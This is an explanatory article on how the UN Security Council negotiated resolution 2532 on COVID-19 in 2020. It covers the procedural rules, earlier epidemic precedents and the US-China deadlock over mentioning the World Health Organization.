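# COVID-19 and the delayed Security Council resolution 2532

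## How the Security Council decides, and what it had done about epidemics before 2020

On 1 July 2020, the United Nations Security Council adopted resolution 2532, its first on the COVID-19 pandemic. In the two-page resolution, the Council demanded a halt to fighting in all the situations on its agenda and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days to let aid and medical help through. All fifteen members voted for it, 100 days after Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for an immediate global ceasefire on 23 March. A dispute between the United States and China over whether the text could mention the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, took up much of that time.

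Security Council members do very little of their bargaining during the vote itself, so a long dispute can still end in a unanimous vote.

### Members, votes and the veto

The Security Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (the P5): China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, in which every UN member state has a seat, elects the other ten (the E10) for two-year terms. In Article 24 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, member states gave the Council "primary responsibility" for international peace and security "in order to ensure prompt and effective action". In Article 25 they also agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, so it can bind all 193 member states.

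Article 27 of the UN Charter sets the voting rules. Procedural decisions, such as what to put on the agenda or whom to invite to speak, need any nine votes. All other decisions need nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. This second requirement is known as the veto, although the Charter does not use the word. According to the UN's *Vote and Majority Required*, a permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain, and the text still passes if it gets nine votes. An elected member cannot block a resolution alone, but any seven members can do so together by withholding their votes.

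*The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), published by the research organisation Security Council Report, lists 141 vetoes by the Soviet Union and then Russia up to the end of March 2019, 85 by the United States and 14 by China. These figures leave out the "hidden" or "pocket" veto, where a permanent member threatens to vote no, or lets others infer that it will, and the sponsors never formally submit their draft. If the sponsors go ahead and the draft is vetoed, their defeat is recorded. Sponsors sometimes seek a veto to show publicly who blocked the draft, which diplomats call veto-baiting. But a vote that exposes the Council's divisions defeats the purpose of a text meant to put the whole Council behind an appeal.

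Pocket vetoes are also hard to study. A draft normally becomes an official document only when its sponsors reasonably expect it to pass, so a draft that is abandoned earlier tends to leave no public record. Accounts of stalled negotiations therefore rely heavily on what diplomats tell journalists and groups such as Security Council Report.

### What the Council can issue

The press statement carries the least weight of the Council's main products and does not count as a decision. The Council's president, an office that passes to a new member every month, issues it on behalf of all fifteen members. Members often use press statements to react fast, for instance after a terrorist attack, though they have taken weeks to agree on one when the subject was sensitive. A presidential statement is a formal decision, which the president reads out, or declares agreed, at a public meeting. Both kinds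 of statement need every member's consent. A resolution is the only one of these products that goes to a vote, so it is the only one that can pass over a member's objection.

A single elected member can block a press statement, which has no legal force, but not a resolution, which may bind every state. Security Council Report's *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026) puts the average over the past decade at 50 to 60 resolutions and 50 to 60 press statements a year. Resolutions have fallen to the low 40s since 2024. Presidential statements run at only 7 to 10 a year and have become rarer, possibly because members who distrust each other find consensus harder to reach.

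As a rule of thumb, the *Handbook* treats what the Council "decides" as binding on states and what it "calls upon" them to do as a recommendation. One resolution can contain both. The International Court of Justice held in 1971 that whether a resolution is binding depends in each case on its wording, the discussions that led to it and the Charter provisions that the Council invoked.

Two chapters of the Charter matter most here. Chapter VI covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, where the Council mostly investigates and recommends. Chapter VII covers enforcement, up to sanctions and the use of force. Before using Chapter VII, the Council must determine under Article 39 that an act of aggression or a breach of the peace has occurred, or that there is a threat to the peace. "Threat to the peace" is the loosest of these terms. The members decide politically what counts as one, and by 2019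 the *Handbook* listed pandemics among the threats they had recognized. After such a finding, Article 40 lets the Council call on the parties to a conflict to comply with provisional measures, such as a ceasefire. The Council does not have to say which article it is using, and often it doesn't. In resolution 2532 the members described the pandemic as "likely to endanger" peace and security, a phrase closer to the language of Chapter VI, and lawyers disagree about what follows from that.

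### From first draft to vote

Every draft has a penholder, the member or members that write it and lead the negotiations. Any member may take this role, but France, the United Kingdom and the United States hold it on most subjects. By the time of the *Handbook*, these three routinely agreed a text among themselves, then negotiated it with China and Russia, and only then showed it to the elected members, often shortly before adoption. Elected members have complained about this for years and have won a larger share of the drafting since 2022. This was still the usual practice in early 2020, so a dispute among the permanent members could delay a text that the ten elected members had not yet seen.

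The penholder first circulates a "zero draft" for comment, usually by email, and revises it over one or more rounds of talks. The choice of a single word can matter a great deal. A UN explainer on how resolutions are made gives an example from the Gaza war, when some members wanted the text to say "ceasefire" and others "cessation of hostilities".

When the penholder thinks the text is nearly ready, it starts a silence procedure, which sets a deadline, normally 24 hours away, after which the draft counts as agreed unless a member objects. Any of the fifteen members may object, which is called breaking silence. An objection has no legal effect, and the sponsor can still put the draft "in blue", meaning in its final form and ready for a vote (the UN used to print such drafts in blue ink). It can do so when talks have succeeded or when they clearly can go no further. The importance of an objection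 depends on who makes it. If an elected member objects, the penholder can count votes and carry on. An objection from a permanent member may be the first sign of a veto, so the penholder usually goes back to private talks.

The Council can complete these steps quickly. In the *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), the current compendium of the Council's working methods, members undertake to allow at least 24 hours under silence and another 24 in blue, "whenever possible". They have sometimes moved faster. In April 2018 they voted on a draft about investigating a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, that Russia had circulated that morning. The Council could also still vote after UN headquarters closed in March 2020. That month, as Gaver and Perera recount in *COVID-19 Symposium*, members agreed to meet by video and vote in writing over 24 hours.

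So the formal steps take about two days, and negotiation takes the rest. Security Council Report estimates that a typical renewal of a peacekeeping mandate or a sanctions regime takes two to three weeks from zero draft to vote. This is a useful comparison for the 100 days, but a somewhat unfair one, because an expiring mandate has a known deadline. If members cannot agree in time, they can also extend the old text for a few months and keep talking, as they did with the UN mission in Afghanistan in March 2026. A first resolution on a new subject has no expiry date to press members to agree and no old text to extend.

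### The WHO and its emergency declarations

The International Health Regulations, last overhauled in 2005, define the WHO's role in an epidemic and require its member states to cooperate in good faith in detecting, reporting and responding to outbreaks. The strongest alarm under these rules is a "public health emergency of international concern", which the WHO's Director-General declares with advice from a committee of experts. When such a committee met on Ebola in August 2014, the WHO's reported grounds for an emergency included that the outbreak was an "extraordinary event" and put the health of other states at risk. The Director-General also issues temporary recommendations to governments, which lapse after three months unless extended.

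The WHO declared COVID-19 a public health emergency of international concern on 30 January 2020. The Director-General called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, when the WHO had counted 118,000 cases in 114 countries, according to Security Council Report's *Pandemics and Security*. Although most people remember the pandemic announcement, Gaver and Perera, then graduate students at Columbia Law School, point out that the emergency declaration carried more legal weight.

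An emergency declaration places no duty on the Security Council. Gaver and Perera observe that the Council can order warring states to stand down but "cannot instruct the same to a virus". They suggest, however, that because the Council can bind states, it could turn the WHO's non-binding recommendations into obligations. On that view, the WHO knows what governments ought to do in an outbreak, and the Council can press them to do it. Council diplomats drafting a text on an epidemic would then have an obvious reason to mention the WHO, and before 2020 they had done so without trouble.

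### The Council's earlier resolutions on epidemics

The Council first took up a disease in January 2000, at a meeting on AIDS in Africa. On 17 July that year it unanimously adopted resolution 1308, which the United States had sponsored and which the UN (2000) announced as the Council's first on a health issue. Its practical measures were modest and mainly concerned peacekeepers. The Council was concerned about the effect of HIV on them, urged states to consider voluntary testing and counselling for the troops they sent, and asked the Secretary-General for more training on prevention. The preamble of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1308 (2000)* (2000) emphasises the roles of the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council in addressing the wider epidemic.

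The Council went much further on Ebola. On 18 September 2014, with the disease spreading through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, it unanimously adopted resolution 2177, which determined that the extent of the outbreak made it a "threat to international peace and security". The Council had never said this of a disease before. The UN press release (2014) gives a record 130 co-sponsors, while The Global Observatory gives 134. Members reasoned mostly that the outbreak might cause unrest and social tension and reverse peacebuilding gains in countries that had recently been at war.

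The resolution refers to the WHO throughout, and at least two of its thirteen operative paragraphs are wholly about the agency's work. The Council recognised the WHO's "central role", took note of its Ebola roadmap of 28 August and its safety protocols, and recalled the International Health Regulations. It urged states to implement the temporary recommendations and encouraged the WHO to strengthen its "technical leadership". Margaret Chan, then the Director-General, briefed the members at the same meeting.

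Despite the gravity of its finding, the Council did not order anyone to do anything in resolution 2177. The operative part uses the verbs "encourages", "calls on", "urges" and "requests", and its only "decides" is about the Council remaining seized of the matter. By the *Handbook*'s rule of thumb, states were free to ignore the resolution's call to lift the travel and border restrictions that were isolating the affected countries.

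The WHO declared Ebola an international emergency on 8 August 2014, when, as Vence reported that day, 1,711 people were known to be infected and 932 had died in West Africa. Resolution 2177 followed 41 days later. The starting point is open to argument, since the Council had already issued a press statement on 9 July, and the presidents of the three countries did not write to ask for a coordinated international response until 29 August, 20 days before the resolution. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, told the Council that cases were doubling every three weeks, a pace at which they would roughly quadruple in 41 days.

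The third precedent, resolution 2439 of 30 October 2018, dealt with Ebola in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where armed groups were attacking the people trying to contain it. The resolution called for an "immediate cessation of hostilities by all armed groups" and demanded safe access for medical staff and their supplies. It also encouraged the Congolese government, the WHO and others responding to the outbreak to keep improving the transparency and accuracy of their daily reporting. It too passed unanimously. About eighteen months later, the United States objected to naming the WHO in a Council text, and China objected to an American proposal for language on transparency.

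On 5 April 2020, when the Council had still said nothing about COVID-19, Security Council Report's *International Peace and Security, and Pandemics* identified plenty of wording in these resolutions that members might reuse. But resolution 2177 was about one region and resolution 2439 about one country, and it was unclear whether the Council would take on a global crisis. The politics had also changed. The United States had prompted the Council's first meetings on AIDS and on Ebola in West Africa, largely to draw attention to crises that other governments were neglecting. COVID-19 already had governments' attention but lacked a coordinated response, and the United States and China, whose agreement mattered most for one, were blaming each other for the virus.

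## March and April 2020: the ceasefire appeal and two separate drafts

The Council last met in its chamber on 12 March 2020, when members renewed the mandate of the UN mission in South Sudan and heard a briefing on Yemen. UN headquarters closed on 16 March except for essential services, and the members had no agreed way to meet or vote. Over the next four weeks they worked out how to vote remotely but could not agree on a pandemic resolution, for reasons that had little to do with the WHO.

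### Voting in writing

In the week of 16 March, diplomats ran about ten test meetings by video, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2020). The harder problem was the legal question of whether a video meeting counted as a meeting of the Council. Members disagreed about this while several mandates were about to expire, including that of the UN mission in Somalia on 31 March. Russia held that it did not count. Security Council Report's *New Security Council Working Methods in the midst of COVID-19* (2020) reports that Russia's reasons ranged from points of law to the difficulty of interpreting into six languages online. Russia also wanted members to keep coming to the chamber, which most of them thought too risky for themselves and for UN staff.

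China, which held the presidency in March, led the talks on a compromise, which it set out in a letter of 27 March. Video meetings would stay informal, and members would vote in writing. Once a draft was "in blue" (in its final form), the president would circulate it and members would have 24 hours to send their votes to the UN Secretariat. A member that missed the deadline would count as absent. The president would circulate the result within three hours of the deadline and announce it by video within twelve, so the whole procedure would take 36 hours at most. Resolutions passed this way would have the same legal status as those passed in the chamber.

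Members used the procedure to pass four resolutions before the end of March, three to renew mandates and one on the safety of peacekeepers. They passed resolution 2532 the same way three months later, as the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 1 July 2020 from the President of the Security Council* (2020) confirms. The argument over procedure probably took attention away from the pandemic in late March, but it can't explain why there was no resolution after 27 March.

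### Estonia's press statement

On 18 March Estonia, then an elected member, made the first attempt at a text by proposing a press statement, which needed every member's consent. *UN Security Council stalemate over virus* (Rater, 2020), an AFP report, quotes from the draft. Estonia wanted members to express concern at the "unprecedented extent" of an outbreak that "may constitute a threat to international peace and security". The draft also called for "full transparency", which some diplomats took as an allusion to American criticism of Chinese secrecy.

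China and South Africa questioned whether the pandemic had anything to do with international peace and security, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19*. They also doubted that the Council's mandate covered some of the contents, such as references to the global economy. Earlier that month, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, had argued that the outbreak was a "public health" matter outside the Security Council's "geopolitical" responsibilities, the Council on Foreign Relations reported.

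China's position was awkward because it had voted for the 2014 resolution on Ebola, and Estonia was suggesting only that COVID-19 might be a threat to peace. But the objection had some merit, since it was less clear than with Ebola what the Council should do about a disease and a recession affecting every country at once.

Accounts differ on who stopped the statement and why. According to Rater's source, South Africa rejected it first, and Russia and China engaged with it for a while before blocking it too. In May, a diplomat told the news site PassBlue that China had been the main opponent and had disliked the references to human rights. *US Pulls the Plug on a UN Global Cease-Fire Resolution* (Inter Press Service, 2020), which includes that account, describes Estonia's text as a draft resolution from early March, so the diplomat's memory may not have been exact. The doubt about the Council's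 mandate may have been sincere, or it may have been the easiest objection to make in public, but one objection was enough to stop the statement. Estonia paused its draft when it became clear that the United States and China were having a larger argument elsewhere.

### Guterres's ceasefire appeal

On 23 March, in *Secretary-General Calls for Global Ceasefire, Citing War-Ravaged Health Systems*, Guterres asked warring parties everywhere to stop fighting immediately. He reasoned that people caught up in wars were also the most exposed to the virus. Health systems in their countries had collapsed, combatants had often attacked the few remaining health workers, and refugees were "doubly vulnerable". A halt in the fighting would open corridors for aid and give diplomats a chance to work.

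The Secretary-General cannot order anyone to stop fighting, so the appeal had no legal force. But it gave Council members something easier to support than a general statement on the pandemic. They could endorse it without taking a view on where the virus came from or which governments had handled it badly. It also made it harder to argue that the disease was outside the Council's responsibilities, since stopping wars is plainly one of them.

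By 3 April, Guterres reported that some 70 states and Pope Francis had endorsed the appeal, and that parties to conflicts in eleven countries had accepted it. He also warned of "a huge distance between declarations and deeds", according to the *Full Transcript of UN Secretary-General's Press Briefing about Appeal for Global Ceasefire*, on the website of the UN's office for Lebanon (UNSCOL).

*Global Ceasefire Call Deserves UN Security Council's Full Support*, a 9 April commentary by the conflict-research organisation International Crisis Group, found that armed groups had widely varying reasons for accepting the appeal. In the Philippines, lockdowns were threatening the food and medical supplies of the Communist Party's supporters, which gave its fighters a practical reason to pause. The ELN, a Colombian guerrilla group, declared a one-month ceasefire in the hope of bringing the government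 back to peace talks. In Cameroon, only one of twelve small separatist groups signed up, possibly to gain international recognition at the expense of the others. In Libya, both sides expressed interest in the appeal and then immediately escalated the fighting. Several of the ceasefires had broken down by early May.

The most important gaps in government support for the ceasefire appeal were on the Security Council itself. Canada organised a joint statement of support that over 70 states signed, including France and the United Kingdom, but the United States, China and Russia did not. The United States objected that a ceasefire could interfere with counter-terrorism operations. China co-signed a statement with members of the G77, a bloc of developing countries, but the signatories praised Guterres for drawing attention to the pandemic's economic effects, not for the ceasefire appeal.

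### The permanent members' draft

President Emmanuel Macron of France had started talks among the permanent members in mid-March, at about the time of Estonia's proposal. According to news reports cited by Security Council Report, he wanted a resolution calling for a worldwide halt to fighting, and a summit where the five leaders would agree on a common approach to the pandemic. The five discussed the French draft only among themselves.

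The talks soon stalled over the name and origin of the virus. The United States insisted that the resolution, which China could veto, name the Chinese city of Wuhan as the source and comment on China's responsibility for worsening the outbreak. Two diplomats quoted anonymously in Bloomberg's *U.S. Bid to Single Out China at UN Stalls Amid Wider Effort* thought agreement unlikely unless the Americans backed down. The United States had just failed to get language critical of China into a joint statement by the Group of Seven, even though China is not a member.

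Besides the place name, the two governments disagreed about whether the Council should deal with the disease at all. China's ambassador had argued that it was a health matter and not for the Council. The Americans thought it was for the Council, but partly because of what China had done. In Fox News' *Coronavirus crisis sparks new tensions between US and China*, a State Department official said that all members must recognise "the threat that China's mishandling of the outbreak poses" to international peace and security. By adopting that wording, the Council would have accused one of its permanent members of endangering the peace. China would almost certainly have vetoed such a text, and nobody put one to a vote.

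The second problem was that Russia and the United States both wanted any ceasefire demand to exempt operations against terrorists. This was much easier to settle than the first, because the two governments wanted the same thing and France only had to find the wording.

Macron meanwhile kept trying to arrange his summit. He and President Donald Trump discussed it by phone on 3 April, according to The Quint's *Trump, Macron Plan UN Security Council Talks on Coronavirus*. In a radio interview broadcast on 15 April, Macron said that Trump, Xi Jinping and Boris Johnson had agreed to a video conference and that he was waiting only for Vladimir Putin. According to Associated Press' *France urging top powers to endorse UN virus cease-fire call*, he hoped to hold it "in the coming days", a month after he had first proposed it.

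### The General Assembly's resolution of 2 April

The General Assembly moved faster than the Security Council, under what looks like a more difficult rule. It could not meet either, so on 27 March it adopted a temporary procedure in which a draft would pass unless a member state objected before a deadline. An Assembly resolution normally needs only a majority, but under this procedure any one of the 193 members could block it.

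Ghana, Indonesia, Liechtenstein, Norway, Singapore and Switzerland drafted a General Assembly resolution entitled "Global solidarity to fight the coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19)". In a letter to member states, the Assembly's president, Muhammad-Bande (2020), put the draft under the silence procedure on 30 March, giving states until 6 p.m. on 2 April to object. None did, and the draft became resolution 74/270, with 188 co-sponsors.

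In it, the Assembly acknowledged the "crucial role played by the World Health Organization" and called on states to apply the WHO's relevant guidelines. The United States could have blocked this wording with one email but did not. This is fairly good evidence that Washington did not yet find mention of the WHO unacceptable, although a government may accept wording in a non-binding Assembly resolution that it would resist in the Council. Inter Press Service later reported that the Americans had objected to supporting the WHO in "all versions" of the Council's draft. Security Council Report dates their objections to 14 April, when Trump announced that he would halt funding to the agency. The later date fits better with the lack of a US objection in the Assembly.

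Russia had circulated a rival Assembly text, co-sponsored by the Central African Republic, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela. It called for solidarity but also for an end to trade wars and to unilateral sanctions that the Security Council had not authorised. The text failed to pass by the same deadline. The European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and Ukraine objected to it, according to diplomats cited in The Day's *UN adopts resolution urging global cooperation on COVID-19*.

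The successful sponsors had kept sanctions and blame out of their text, which helps to explain why it passed so easily. They had also left out the pandemic's effect on conflicts, as Crisis Group noted, so the ceasefire appeal still lacked the endorsement of any UN body. In *UNGA Resolution on COVID-19*, the six countries' foreign ministers (Botchwey, Marsudi and colleagues, 2020) called the resolution "an overdue first step". Almost three months later, France and Tunisia got around the deadlock over the WHO by referring to the resolution.

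### The elected members' draft

At the end of March, with the permanent members stalled, Tunisia circulated its own draft resolution endorsing the ceasefire appeal to the other nine elected members. A resolution needs nine votes, so if all ten had agreed on a text, the permanent members would have had to accept it or veto it in public, although the ten still expected to negotiate with them first. According to Crisis Group, early versions also covered global health and economic issues, which even sympathetic diplomats thought were outside the Council's remit.

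The ten elected members then disagreed over sanctions. Guterres had suggested at a G20 summit on 26 March waiving sanctions that could undermine a country's ability to respond to the pandemic. South Africa wanted the Council to support lifting or waiving such sanctions, and cited his suggestion along with similar calls from the African Union and the Southern African Development Community. Several other elected members agreed.

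The European members, Belgium, Estonia and Germany, replied that the permanent members, especially the United States, would never accept South Africa's request. They were also uneasy about what the language might imply for the European Union's own sanctions, which they said already contained humanitarian exemptions. South Africa was asking for something the Secretary-General had proposed, while the Europeans wanted a draft that could pass. Both aims were reasonable, but the ten elected members could not fully satisfy both in one text.

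Experts from the ten missions negotiated on 6 and 8 April. On the evening of 8 April, Tunisia placed the draft under silence among the elected members, hoping for agreement around the time of the Council's first meeting on the pandemic, on 9 April.

### The Council's first meeting on the pandemic

Nine elected members, all except South Africa, asked for a Council meeting in a letter of 2 April. On the same day, more than 190 civil society organisations wrote to the Secretary-General and Council members to complain of the Council's inaction, according to Security Council Report. The Dominican Republic, which had taken over the presidency from China, convened the meeting as a closed video conference on 9 April.

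Guterres told members that the pandemic "poses a significant threat to the maintenance of international peace and security", which was the point that China and South Africa had questioned three weeks earlier. His briefing, published as the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's remarks to the UN Security Council on the COVID-19 pandemic*, listed eight dangers:

- People might lose trust in public institutions, especially if they thought that the authorities had mishandled the outbreak or hidden its extent.
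- The economic damage could destabilise fragile and poorer countries.
- Postponing elections, or going ahead with them, could create political tension.
- Some parties to conflicts might use the uncertainty to escalate.
- Terrorist groups might strike while governments were distracted, and he was particularly worried about the Sahel.
- The pandemic had exposed weaknesses that gave an insight into how a bioterrorist attack might unfold, which could make one more likely.
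- Peace talks and mediation had stalled because people could not travel.
- Human rights were suffering, through hate speech, unequal access to health care and growing authoritarianism.

Guterres argued mainly that the virus would weaken governments, economies and peace processes, and that this would lead to violence. Council members had accepted much the same reasoning about Ebola in 2014. He asked them for "a signal of unity and resolve", which he thought would carry great weight.

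Members responded with press elements, a few agreed lines that the president passes to journalists after a closed meeting. Inter Press Service described these as the weakest formal response the Council can give in public. Members expressed "support for all efforts of the Secretary-General" concerning the pandemic's potential impact on countries in conflict, and recalled the need for unity and solidarity with those affected. They did not mention the ceasefire appeal or repeat his claim that the pandemic threatened peace. The phrase "all efforts" could cover both the appeal and his suggestion about sanctions without committing any member to either. Members had been more specific in an earlier press statement on Afghanistan, in which they encouraged the government and the Taliban to halt hostilities in light of COVID-19.

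### What members had settled by mid-April

Shortly after the meeting, South Africa broke silence on the elected members' draft because of the sanctions issue. Belgium and Germany did not want to delay the text further and agreed to add language on sanctions, though they knew the permanent members would probably remove it. Estonia still had reservations. The ten elected members therefore put two paragraphs in square brackets, the usual way of marking wording that is not agreed. In one, the Council would encourage states to ease economic measures that could impede the fight against COVID-19. In the other, it would address humanitarian exemptions under existing sanctions regimes.

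France had made more progress with the permanent members. China and the United States had agreed that the resolution would call the virus COVID-19, without the reference to Wuhan that the United States had wanted. France had also added an exemption for counter-terrorism operations, which allowed Russia and the United States to accept an endorsement of the global ceasefire. The United States still wanted language on "transparency", apparently aimed at China, and offered to drop it only in late April.

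Security Council Report judged that negotiations on both drafts had largely concluded by 14 April, 22 days after the ceasefire appeal. France and Tunisia could now merge the two drafts. Sanctions were the main question left unresolved in the elected members' talks. That day, Trump announced that the United States would halt its funding to the WHO while it reviewed the agency's handling of the pandemic.

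## April to July 2020: the deadlock over naming the WHO and how it ended

On 14 April 2020, 78 days before the Council adopted resolution 2532, President Trump announced a halt to WHO funding. At his press briefing, according to the White House transcript, he accused the agency of "severely mismanaging and covering up the spread of the coronavirus". His decision also changed what US diplomats could accept in New York. From then on, the United States opposed any mention of the WHO in the resolution, while China insisted on one.

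### What the United States and China wanted

The next day, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Is Demanding Accountability From the World Health Organization* (2020) put American funding of the WHO at $400 million to $500 million a year, about ten times what China paid. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China deadlock over UN coronavirus action deepens*, Trump also called the WHO "China-centric" and accused it of promoting Chinese "disinformation" about the outbreak, which the WHO denied. CNN reported that officials in his administration argued that more openness from China in the first weeks might have kept the outbreak from becoming a pandemic. If they were right, a resolution that praised the WHO without addressing the reporting of outbreaks would have left out the most useful lesson for the next one.

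This was the stated reason for wanting language on "transparency". The Conversation's *Coronavirus*, a commentary on the resolution, gives a less high-minded reason. It says US diplomats moved from demanding that Wuhan be named to demanding transparency over the virus's origins, as another way to embarrass China. Trump had regularly praised both China and the WHO early in the pandemic and turned on them as American cases rose. His reversal is evidence about his motives, but not about whether the complaint was fair.

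A Chinese diplomat set out the other side's case to the state news agency Xinhua on 9 May. In China Daily's *US responsible for Security Council impasse over resolution on COVID-19* (2020), the diplomat argued that the WHO was coordinating the global response and that developing countries, especially in Africa, depended on its help. The diplomat also pointed out that the Council had fully recognised the WHO's role in its Ebola resolution, with broad support.

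China was right about the precedent. The 2018 resolution on Ebola in the Congo mentioned both the WHO and transparency, so members could also have cited it to support a text that gave each government what it wanted. But in 2020 everyone would have read "transparency" as a criticism of China.

In International Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council’s Coronavirus Response* (2020), Richard Gowan and Ashish Pradhan judged that China's first priority was to keep any criticism of its handling of the disease, even implicit, out of the text, and that the chance to embarrass the United States for abandoning the WHO also appealed to it. The talks fit this reading fairly well, since China gave up an explicit mention of the WHO by 7 May but did not give way on transparency.

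The United States threatened to veto a text that named the WHO, and China threatened to veto one that did not mention it, according to diplomats cited in the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*, an AFP report. France and Tunisia therefore needed a phrase that China would accept as a mention of the agency but that the United States could interpret differently.

### The merged draft

France and Tunisia circulated their merged draft on 21 April and presented it to the other members at a closed video meeting two days later. They left the hardest question, the language on the WHO, "to be decided at the end of the negotiation", according to a note in the draft quoted by Inter Press Service. Gowan, who follows the UN for Crisis Group, called the text partly "a face-saving device" for a Council that had done almost nothing, but also saw some real benefits in it, according to an AFP report in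 the Pakistani newspaper Daily Times.

The rest of the text caused little disagreement. On 27 April the penholders circulated a revision incorporating all the comments that did not directly contradict each other. They lengthened the humanitarian pause from 30 days to 90 because some members thought 30 days was too short to deliver the aid the pandemic required. They also added language on the role of women in the response.

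Around this time the United States offered to withdraw all its other proposed changes, including the language on transparency, but still refused any reference to the WHO. Members who cared most about the ceasefire then urged China to give way. Security Council Report, the main source for this stage of the talks, does not name these members. One diplomat told AFP that the ball was now in "the Chinese camp".

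At another closed meeting on 5 May, Russia, Indonesia, Niger, South Africa, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines and Vietnam also spoke in favour of mentioning the WHO. They worried that leaving it out during a pandemic would send a bad signal. With China, they had seven votes, just enough to block a resolution without a veto. Nobody reported that they planned to do so, but the penholders could hardly treat the reference as a demand from China alone.

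The Chinese diplomat who spoke to Xinhua went further and claimed that every member except one wanted a resolution that supported the WHO. Those members may well have preferred one, but some of them had just been asking China to accept a resolution without that support.

### The compromise of 7 May

France had a revised draft ready on 5 May but held it back while it looked for a compromise between the United States and China, which it found on 7 May. In the new wording, members stressed the "urgent need to support all countries" and "all relevant entities of the United Nations system, including specialized health agencies". Despite the plural, this referred to the WHO without naming it, because the WHO is the UN's only specialised health agency.

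China accepted the wording. Several diplomats told PassBlue that senior US officials had also shown signs of accepting it on the evening of Thursday 7 May. The penholders put the draft under silence procedure until 2 p.m. on Friday. Hopes were high, partly because Estonia, which held the Council presidency in May, was hosting an online meeting that day for the 75th anniversary of the end of the Second World War in Europe. More than 50 ministers took part, and most called for multilateralism.

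Around noon on Friday, the United States broke silence, telling the other fourteen members that it "cannot support the current draft". Borger (2020) reported in The Guardian that the Americans objected to the phrase about health agencies.

Russia also asked for more time that day. It wanted a clause on lifting sanctions that held up medical supplies, which Borger took to mean US measures against Iran and Venezuela. Most Council diplomats expected Russia to drop the point or abstain, since otherwise it would cast the only veto against a ceasefire. So it was the American objection that stopped the draft.

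The headlines slightly overstated how certain it was that the United States had agreed on Thursday. Negotiators told AFP that it had, and Security Council Report writes that the penholders started the silence procedure on the understanding that the United States was "amenable". Both accounts rely on anonymous diplomats, some of whom had an interest in blaming the Americans. In its published comments, the State Department did not address whether the United States had agreed. It accused China of having "repeatedly blocked compromises" and of using the resolution to spread "false narratives" about its response to the outbreak in Wuhan.

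Still, the accounts agree. In Crisis Group's later version, which explains the others, Gowan and Pradhan write that US and Chinese officials in New York were ready to accept the indirect reference, but Washington then rejected it. One diplomat told Borger at the time that the Americans had "changed their mind within the American system". The diplomat could not tell whether they needed a few more days or someone very senior had ruled the wording out. Nothing published since identifies who made the decision.

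The State Department said that the Council should adopt either a resolution limited to supporting a ceasefire or a broader one that fully addressed the need for "transparency and accountability". With the second option, the United States revived a demand that, according to AFP's diplomatic sources, it had dropped more than a week earlier.

### The vote that France and Tunisia did not call

Some members had wanted to put the draft to a vote in early May to find out whether either government would veto a ceasefire in a pandemic. France and Tunisia declined, according to Crisis Group. Gowan and Pradhan suggest that the other members did not care enough about the resolution to challenge the two powers.

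The legal scholar Pavone, in *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, argues that the sponsors had more leverage than they realised, because the veto applies to binding decisions and not to recommendations. On his view, the Council could have kept at least a "nuanced" reference to the WHO and adopted the text against an American vote. This is hard to reconcile with Article 27 of the Charter, which exempts only procedural matters from the veto. The same article sets a special voting rule for "decisions under Chapter VI", where the Council mostly makes recommendations, so the general rule was evidently meant to cover recommendations too.

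A vote would therefore have been risky. After 7 May, the main uncertainty was how the United States would vote, since China was saying that it supported the compromise text. If the United States had abstained, the Council would have had its resolution about seven weeks earlier, but if it had voted no, there would have been a recorded veto against a text backing the Secretary-General's appeal while armed groups were deciding whether to keep their ceasefires.

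### The Estonian-German text

On 12 May, Estonia and Germany circulated a shorter draft that did not mention the WHO. It had five main points, compared with nine in the French-Tunisian text, according to The National's *Coronavirus*. Estonia and Germany took their language from earlier resolutions or from passages that all fifteen members had already accepted. They kept the demand for a general ceasefire, the 90-day pause and the exception for fighting jihadist groups.

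This was the first of the two options that the State Department had offered on 8 May, and the United States welcomed it. "All we want to see is a resolution that states the ceasefire," said Kelly Craft, the US ambassador to the UN, on 14 May. US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had phoned Estonia's foreign minister on the day the draft came out. An AFP report in the Daily Times quotes one diplomat as saying that "everybody knows who is behind the new draft". Gowan viewed the sponsors more kindly and thought they were trying to clean up a mess the Americans had made.

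Estonia and Germany had not coordinated with France, which was unhappy about the rival text, and other diplomats did not see how the Council could reconcile the two. But the draft failed mainly because it required a further concession from China. On 7 May China had accepted an indirect mention of the WHO instead of an explicit one. On 12 May, after the United States had backed out of that deal, China was asked to accept no mention at all. In the closed meeting, according to one diplomat, China said only that it favoured swift action. By Thursday a Chinese diplomat was telling Reuters that there was "no possibility for adoption of the German and Estonian draft", and that the French-Tunisian text still had overwhelming support.

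The short draft made sense for members who only wanted the Council to back a ceasefire. Its sponsors had removed the disputed sentence, but this was not a neutral change because one side wanted the sentence included.

At a meeting on 21 May, France and Tunisia said that they would keep looking for an agreement, but very little happened for about a month. Late in May, Trump announced that the United States would end its relationship with the WHO, which is unlikely to have given its diplomats more room to compromise. Aid and policy groups had already criticised the delay. In a joint statement of 19 May published by the International Rescue Committee (2020), the aid group's head, David Miliband, called the Council's paralysis "shameful". Robert Malley, then president of Crisis Group, complained that the United States and China had used the talks for a "blame-game" over the origins of the virus.

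### A reference to another resolution

In June, France and Tunisia tried wording that did not mention the WHO. The Council would say in its preamble that it had "considered" General Assembly resolution 74/270, which praised the agency, but would not comment on that resolution's contents.

The other members supported the idea first, then the United States approved it, and then China accepted. This order probably helped, because by the time China had to answer, refusing would have made it the only member blocking the resolution, after it had spent weeks blaming the United States for blocking it.

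It is less obvious why the United States agreed to this after rejecting "specialized health agencies", since both phrases pointed to the WHO. One likely reason is that the May draft would have had members stress an urgent need to support the agency, a month after Trump had cut off US funding. The wording the United States accepted said that the Council had "considered" a resolution, which commits nobody to anything, and the United States had let that resolution pass in April without objecting. It also got a change it wanted on sanctions elsewhere in the text. No US official seems to have explained the decision in public, so this is partly guesswork.

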